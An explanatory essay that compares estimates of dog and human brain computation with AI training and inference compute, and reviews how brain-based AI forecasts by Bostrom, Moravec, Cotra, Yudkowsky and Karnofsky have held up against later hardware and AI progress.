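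Neurons also differ in ways a count ignores. *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* lists the number of connections, the distance between neurons and signal speed. These correspond to a computer's interconnect and latency. Birds' neurons are small and close together, so each one may contribute more.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object to viewing the cortex as an onboard computer that varies mainly in capacity, because they think cognition can't be separated from the senses and movements it serves. Insects show how much a small brain can do when it suits its body. According to *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a worker honeybee has about 810,000 neurons, and about 430,000 of them process what it sees. Some wasps and beetles are the size of an amoeba and have 10,000 brain cells or fewer, yet they can fly, mate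 and find hosts.

Cortical neuron count is probably a better guide than brain mass to the relative intelligence of very different species, but the evidence is too thin to say with much confidence that it is the best predictor. A dog has about twice as many cortical neurons as a cat, but nobody can tell from this whether dogs are more intelligent, or by how much.

### Why forty dogs don't make a person

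Dividing a person's neuron count by a dog's gives 38 for the whole brain and about 30 for the cortex. If each dog's brain runs at 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, 38 dogs together reach Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, but they still can't read.

The obvious difference is the interconnect. Billions of neurons inside one brain can pass signals to each other within milliseconds, while two dogs have to communicate through barks, smells and posture, which carry very little of what either brain is doing. A pack is therefore good at work that divides easily. Thirty-eight dogs can search 38 fields for a lost child in the time one dog takes to search one. But if a problem is too hard for one dog to understand, the others don't help much, because they can't divide the thinking among themselves.

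The dogs also duplicate each other's work. Each brain spends part of its capacity on breathing, balance and recognizing food, and most of the dogs know much the same things. A human brain doesn't contain 38 copies of this knowledge, so it can use the extra neurons for something else, such as language.

Chips avoid part of this problem because engineers can connect 38 computers, each with the capacity of a dog's brain, and run one human-sized network on them. But a programmer or a training process still has to supply that network, and without it the computers are equivalent to 38 separate dog brains.

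People accomplish more by cooperating than dogs do because language lets them share more of their thoughts. A research team can solve problems that no member could solve alone, though a large team often loses time to meetings. Copies of an AI system might cooperate better than people, since they can exchange long texts quickly or combine what they have learned into one set of parameters. A group's total FLOP/s doesn't measure how well its members can cooperate.

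### What a puppy learns in a year

A computer fast enough to run a trained brain may be far too slow to train one. At the central estimate, a dog's brain performs

2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

in its first year, by the end of which many dogs are nearly adult. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 24,000 times as much. Even at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the top of the range for a dog, GPT-4's training took about 200 times as much.

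An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak could do all the puppy's computation in about 24 days, if memory didn't slow it down. The same chip would need about 1,600 years to train GPT-4 (calculated).

The puppy needs so little computation because the figure starts at birth, when evolution has already shaped much of its behavior. A newborn puppy can find its mother and suckle. A young border collie may start to stalk sheep before anyone teaches it to, because shepherds spent generations breeding from dogs that did. The figure does include some learning, because Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain allowed for the computation needed to change synapses.

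However, a dog's genes can't hold all of its knowledge. A dog's genome has about 2.4 billion letters of two bits each, or 0.6 gigabytes. Storing the strengths of a dog's synapses takes 3 terabytes, 5,000 times as much. Genes can specify the general layout of the brain, how its synapses change with experience, and what a puppy finds interesting, pleasant or frightening, but experience has to set most of the synapses.

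This inheritance could still save an enormous amount of learning. A language model typically starts training with random parameters, while a puppy starts with a brain shaped by natural selection over a vast number of ancestors. Forecasters' estimates of the computing done by all those ancestors far exceed the computing used in any training run. The comparison isn't entirely one-sided, though, because the figure for GPT-4 covers only one training run and also leaves out the failed experiments and earlier models from which researchers learned how to design it.

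The puppy's experience may also be better for learning. It can push a ball, see what happens and push it again, while a language model in its main phase of training gets whatever text comes next. People also learn from much less text. A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would read about 10 billion words, while Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, trained on about a trillion tokens.

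Training a model is expensive, but a company can then copy the parameters to thousands of computers. This is a large advantage over dogs, because each puppy has to learn for itself.

### A language model with a dog's operation count

Mistral Large 4, an October 2026 language model from Mistral AI, roughly matches the estimated speed of a dog's brain. It uses 49 billion parameters for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. At 100 tokens a second, the model needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is between the dog estimates based on Moravec (6 × 10¹²) and Carlsmith (2.6 × 10¹³).

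The match depends partly on how fast the model runs. At ten tokens a second, it would need only a tenth as many operations per second but would write the same answers. The model also concentrates its operations on fewer parts, using each of its 49 billion parameters 100 times a second. A dog has at least 60 times as many synapses, but on Carlsmith's figures each receives a signal once a second or less.

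With this much computing, a language model can translate a contract, write a program or explain a proof, none of which a dog can do. A dog can run across wet rocks, catch a ball, follow a scent through a wood and notice that its owner is about to go out. A language model might describe very well how to catch a ball, but describing it doesn't involve moving muscles at the right moment.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that language models understand the physical world less well than a house cat does. He blames their reliance on text, which leaves out most of what an animal learns by watching and moving, often because people consider it too obvious to write down. He is probably right that skill with language is a poor measure of this kind of understanding. But a cat can't take most of the tests that language models take, so whether a model is smarter than a cat depends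 heavily on which abilities are counted. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and their scale can't be used to rate a dog.

Robots seem to offer a fairer comparison because they have to deal with the same world as a dog. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them, though they didn't always succeed. A dog can't load a dishwasher, but it can get through a strange house, up the stairs and over the toys on the floor, without anyone having collected examples of how to do it.

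Robots also tend to have much less computing power on board than a data center has. At one byte per parameter, running Mistral Large 4 for one user at 100 tokens a second means reading 4.9 terabytes from memory every second. The small GPUs that fit a robot's space and battery typically read a few hundred gigabytes a second. At 300 gigabytes a second, that works out to about six tokens a second. A data center could run the model and send instructions by radio, but then the robot would have to wait for each message. That delay is acceptable for choosing which room to clean, but much less so for staying upright on wet rocks.

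A clumsy robot is weak evidence that a dog's operation count is too low for a dog's abilities, because the robot may lack the computing, the training data or a good enough body. Mistral Large 4 is better evidence on the narrower question of whether matching a dog's operation count is enough to match its abilities. The model has about the right count, but its abilities are nothing like a dog's, so the count can't be enough on its own.

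### The case for compute

The best reason to take operation counts seriously comes from AI. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, even though they didn't use compute to calculate the capability scores. Their average figures imply that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 2.65.

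The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so compute seems to account for a little under half of the progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important algorithms work best on large machines, the two contributions can't be cleanly separated.

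The AI researcher Jacob Cannell has extended the argument to animals. In his model, the abilities of a successful brain or network depend mainly on how much computation it does while it learns:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each step, and T is the number of steps. For a cat, Cannell multiplies 1.2 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and the 20 million seconds a cat takes to mature, which gives about 2 × 10²¹. The table shows some of his results and also includes GPT-4 and a dog, which he did not cover. The dog's figure uses his method over one year.

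| System | Operations while learning |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, which names objects in pictures (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Dog (arithmetic) | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft (2022) | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3, a language model (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human, to age 30 | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |

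This simple model explains quite a lot. It ranks the animals in a sensible order, based on how long they take to mature as well as the size of their brains. A raven has about as many neurons as a dog but ranks higher because Cannell assumes it takes about three years to mature. The model also fits the history of neural networks, which became more general as researchers trained them with more computing. And it explains human intelligence without assuming that human brains work in a special way. Cannell thinks the human brain is an enlarged primate brain that learns for longer, and that language let people learn from the experience of earlier generations.

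The comparisons between animals and machines are much looser. Cannell placed VPT between a cat and a raven because it could make diamond tools in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. But VPT learned by imitating people in 70,000 hours of video. A cat could not have learned to make the tools from those videos, though it can do things VPT couldn't, such as catch mice. GPT-4 ranks above a person, even though in 2023 it couldn't do many things that people found easy. Cannell can reply that his estimates are accurate only to within about a factor of ten, and that enough compute makes human-level ability possible rather than certain.

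He also treats neurons inconsistently. When he explains why elephants don't outrank people, he points out that neurons in the cerebellum have very few synapses. But he assumes 1,000 synapses for every neuron in the cat, even though more than three-quarters of a cat's neurons are in its cerebellum. Leaving out the cerebellar neurons would reduce the cat's total to about 5 × 10²⁰ (arithmetic). The change is within his margin of error, but it would put the cat level with AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

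Cannell's list includes the computers that secured the digital currency Ethereum from 2018 to 2022 by repeating a simple calculation. He estimates that this hardware could have performed 5 × 10²⁸ operations in that time, 5,000 times as many as a human brain performs by age 30, yet the system learned nothing. He excludes such systems by limiting his model to networks with flexible designs and efficient learning algorithms. That condition is reasonable, but it means that someone has to solve the software problem before anyone can use the operation count to predict anything.

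Algorithms also become more efficient over time. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, so a network in 2026 would need about 1,300 times less than one from 2022. If a network had matched a dog in both ability and operations in 2022, a network that matched the dog's ability in 2026 would rank far below the dog in Cannell's table.

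## How have forecasts based on brain-scale hardware turned out?

Forecasters who expect machine intelligence to follow brain-scale hardware have been much better at predicting when computers would be fast enough than how soon intelligence would follow.

### Bostrom's dates

In December 1997, the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that speed would double every 12 to 18 months. On that basis, supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁴ operations a second, between 2004 and 2008, and Bostrom's own upper estimate, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024.

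Both dates proved accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005. China's Sunway TaihuLight passed the upper figure in 2016, with a theoretical peak of about 1.25 × 10¹⁷, and America's Summit passed it on a standard speed test in 2018. Bostrom was slightly less accurate when he relied on IBM's plans. In 2000 he expected Blue Gene to exceed 10¹⁵ by around 2005, nearly four times what it had achieved by that October.

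The forecast dates held because engineers added processors. TaihuLight had more than ten million cores, each running at only 1.45 gigahertz. The National Research Council put the improvement in single processors at 100-fold per decade until 2004 and twofold per decade afterwards. At those rates, if the number of processors had stayed at its 1997 level, the fastest machine would have reached 10¹⁴ operations a second in about 2020 and would have needed another century to reach 10¹⁷ (our calculation).

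Bostrom also expected leading AI labs to have this much computing power within ten years of the first supercomputers to reach it. For the lower estimate, that meant between 2014 and 2018. By 2017, a single Nvidia V100 could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

His forecast for neuroscience was much too early. He guessed that by 2012 researchers would know enough about how the brain learns, and how it is organized at birth, to use the same principles in a computer. He called this "a wild guess" and based it partly on how quickly computational neuroscience had grown since 1982 and partly on new tools for recording from many neurons. Those tools have improved greatly, but neuroscientists still don't agree on how the brain learns.

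AI developers went ahead without an answer and trained their networks with backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to an error. Bostrom had doubted that this method would scale, because in 1997 it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He thought that Hebbian learning, which is closer to what real synapses do, might scale better. Backpropagation turned out to be the method that worked, but Bostrom was right to expect more from networks that learn than from programs like CYC, into which people had been typing facts for over a decade.

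It is too early to judge Bostrom's forecast for superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 1997 paper made a case for its arrival by about 2033. In 2008 he explained that he had never meant to deny that there was also a case against it, and that he put the probability of its arrival by then below 50 percent.

### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

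*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains why Moravec revised his forecasts several times. In the early 1970s, Moravec compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and concluded that matching a brain would take about 10¹² operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers did about 10⁶. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought those computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

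Moravec's first plan, in 1974, was to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers into one parallel machine. He thought this would take about ten years and a few billion dollars. Nobody paid for it, so he turned to machines that other people would build anyway.

The table compares his hardware forecasts with what happened. The prices of the graphics cards are Nvidia's list prices when they went on sale.

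| Forecast made | Operations a second | Machine | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips | About 1984 | Nobody built it |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | Late 1990s | 1.5 × 10¹² by December 1997 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer | About 2010 | Several by the early 2000s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 | A $699 graphics card in 2017 |
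| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | A $1,999 graphics card in 2025 |

The last card in the table, the RTX 5090, has 21,760 small cores. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so at its rated clock speed the card can do

21,760 cores × 2 operations × 2.41 × 10⁹ cycles a second ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

US consumer prices nearly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so the card's $1,999 list price was about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Shops often charged more than that, the card needs a computer around it, and a FLOP isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions. Even so, his forecast was close for one made 27 years earlier. An ordinary Intel processor had reached the card's clock speed by 2002, so nearly all the later improvement came from doing more in each cycle.

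His forecast for memory was much less accurate. By his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, a computer this fast should have 100 terabytes, but the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

The hardware forecasts look more accurate than the accompanying forecasts of intelligence. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 revised the date to 2040. The later date partly reflects his view that nobody would use an expensive supercomputer to imitate one person when people were much cheaper, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

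Yet in the same 1998 paper he explained how AI companies would get around this. Large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from huge collections of examples, and the company would copy the results into many robots. Companies now train and distribute language models in roughly this way. A company that can sell a trained model to millions of customers has good reason to spend billions of dollars on the computer that trains it, long before the same computing power costs $1,000.

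### Lizards, mice and language models

In his book *Robot* (1999), Moravec expected robots to have roughly the abilities of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040. Robots haven't followed this order. Robots that tidy unfamiliar kitchens can load a dishwasher, which no mouse or monkey does, but a mouse is far better at climbing, squeezing through gaps and looking after itself. Language models, which have no body, write programs and explain proofs.

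Moravec's 1998 paper contains a better guide to what happened. He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and memorization were in the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and the highest peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He expected the water to cover even the peaks within about fifty years. Computers did become good at mathematics before housework, as this picture suggests.

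Social interaction fits Moravec's forecast less well. He expected conversation and physical movement to be among the last abilities machines would acquire, but language models could converse fluently while robots still struggled with stairs. Developers had a huge amount of written conversation to train on and very little data on how to move a robot's limbs. Computing power alone therefore doesn't determine the order in which machines acquire abilities.

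### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Bostrom compared the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain, which leaves out the computing needed for training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to account for training in a report that used what she called biological anchors to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she described transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. More precisely, it would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

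Her method works like this:

1. Choose the size of a neural network by comparing the computation it does per second with Carlsmith's estimates for the human brain.
2. Use the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how many training examples one of that size would need.
3. Decide how long each example lasts. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right, but one that plans a research project might have to work for months first.
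4. Multiply these together to get the computing needed for training.
5. Project how much computing the largest AI project could afford each year, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms, and find the year in which it is enough.

Suppose, for example, that a network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples. If each lasts one second, training takes

10¹⁵ × 10¹³ × 1 = 10²⁸ FLOP

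which is about 500 times the estimate for GPT-4. If each example lasts an hour, training takes 3.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and if each lasts a year, 3 × 10³⁵ (arithmetic). The length of the examples can therefore matter far more than the brain's FLOP/s.

Since nobody knew the right length, Cotra calculated the result for several lengths and weighted each. She also included some very different anchors. The most extreme was the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history, over 10⁴⁰ FLOP, in case developers had to repeat all of evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the combined result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Other accounts give the median as 2050.

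In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. She had decided that AI wouldn't need to automate all of science to be transformative, because automating AI research would soon lead to the rest. It also seemed possible for AI to learn programming from short examples. And her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low.

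She has continued to find her forecasts too slow. In January 2026, while working at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, she predicted how well these systems would write software by the end of the year. With about ten months of the year left, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that these predictions already felt "much too conservative".

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

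In 2021 Yudkowsky argued against forecasts of this kind in an imaginary dialogue. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He argued that brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to have any value. He thought they used computation just as differently, and that people took comparisons of computation seriously only because they knew less about it.

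He also argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much computing they need at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but have little idea about the other two. Because knowledge tends to grow, a calculation based on today's methods will probably overestimate how much computing later methods need.

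Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two or three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the past and found it implied that researchers in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo used a decade later. That seems very unlikely, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, which also suggests that assuming one steady rate of improvement is too simple.

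Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI the way Cotra had modelled, and that computing wasn't the only obstacle. But he thought the calculation still gave a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI would take, because by the time a company could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody would probably have done it or found a cheaper way.

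According to Cotra's figures, by 2060 developers could afford to train networks ten times the size of a human brain on very long tasks. They would also have had forty years to improve their algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky therefore said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He gave it at least a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

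An upper limit of this kind depends on the brute-force method working at all, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes him as suspecting that a brain-sized GPT-3, trained with the techniques of the time, would level off at about what GPT-4 could do. Karnofsky thought something not too different from GPT-3 could well be enough, given decades of further innovation.

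Karnofsky's defence also doesn't cover every use of the report. Cotra expected her estimates to be too late in some respects and too early in others, and concluded that they were best read as a "rough central estimate". Yudkowsky had good reason to object to that reading, because a limit on how late something will happen doesn't show when it is most likely to happen.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about Moravec's 1988 forecast. Yudkowsky regarded it as an early example of the same mistake, and mentioned Platt's law, the joke that people always predict human-level AI thirty years ahead. Moravec doesn't fit the law very well, since his forecasts were 22 years ahead in 1988 and 41 years ahead in 1999. Karnofsky found the 1988 forecast impressive, because most people at the time would have said human-level AI was nowhere in sight. He read it as a prediction for 2010 to 2020, which is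 more generous than holding Moravec to 2010.

### What happened after 2020

By 2026, AI systems had passed many tests written for human experts. Their developers had trained networks loosely inspired by neurons, using far more computing than before. They hadn't copied any animal's brain, and nobody had first built a machine with the abilities of a mouse and then one with those of a dog.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Her forecast depended on effective compute, which is the computing available for training multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year, because developers used 3.6 times as much computing each year and their algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

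A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If transformative AI takes 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹², which takes

12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

The calculated date is 2042 at the first growth rate and 2032 at the second. If the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is wrong by a factor of 100, the date moves by less than four years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. A forecast can therefore be reasonable despite a large error in the brain estimate, but an error in the growth rate can move the date by a decade.

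Cotra's largest error was her estimate that algorithms improve by about 30 percent a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate is higher. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and algorithms have improved faster on harder tasks.

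Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed how much depended on it, and Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that she had used fixed growth rates instead of a range. As a result, she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got a date of 2030. This suggests that one or two wrong inputs caused most of Cotra's error. It doesn't show that the rest of the model is right, since 2030 hasn't arrived and Crox had five more years of data than Cotra.

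So far, there is better evidence that AI progress follows computing power than that brains show how much computing power is needed. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate for the brain in 2005, and Bostrom wrote that October that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Nothing special happened when TaihuLight passed Bostrom's upper estimate in 2016 either. AI kept improving as developers trained larger networks for longer, whether or not their computers matched a particular brain's speed.

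Yudkowsky was therefore right that the brain's operation count is little help in predicting dates, but the new kind of AI he expected hasn't been needed yet. Models trained since GPT-4 are much better, but developers have also changed how they train them, for example by rewarding successful chains of reasoning, so the improvement isn't a clean test of his suspicion. Still, these changes have built on large neural networks, as Cotra's model required, instead of replacing them.

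Even if a forecast gets the date of human-level AI right, that wouldn't prove the brain estimate behind it was sound. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for the late 2020s, which now looks far more plausible than it did then. He also expected a $1,000 computer to do 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2023, which by our calculation is about 190 times what the RTX 5090 could do two years later. If human-level AI arrives on his schedule, it will have done so without the cheap hardware he based the date on.

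### What forecasters use now

Forecasters now have AI systems that do useful work, so they can measure progress directly instead of comparing computers with brains. Many use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert.

The AI Futures Project uses these measurements to predict when a company will have an "automated coder", which it defines as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters choose the time horizon such a system would need, then estimate when AI will reach it. Suppose the horizon is now one hour and the system needs a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then double 11 times, which takes 44 months at four months per doubling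 and about 60 months at five and a half.

This method also depends on an uncertain threshold. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project reduced the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. He and his colleague Eli Lifland also shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

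METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do a year's work has to extrapolate far beyond that. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds evidence from AI companies' revenue and from uplift, which is how much AI speeds up its users' work. The forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) depends partly on how useful AI already is for AI research, because useful systems help developers build the next ones sooner.

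These forecasts still involve computing power. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder will require. Cotra used the brain for the same purpose. Time horizons are closer to what forecasters want to predict, but they mostly measure programming and similar computer work, so they help little in predicting when a robot will be as agile as a dog.
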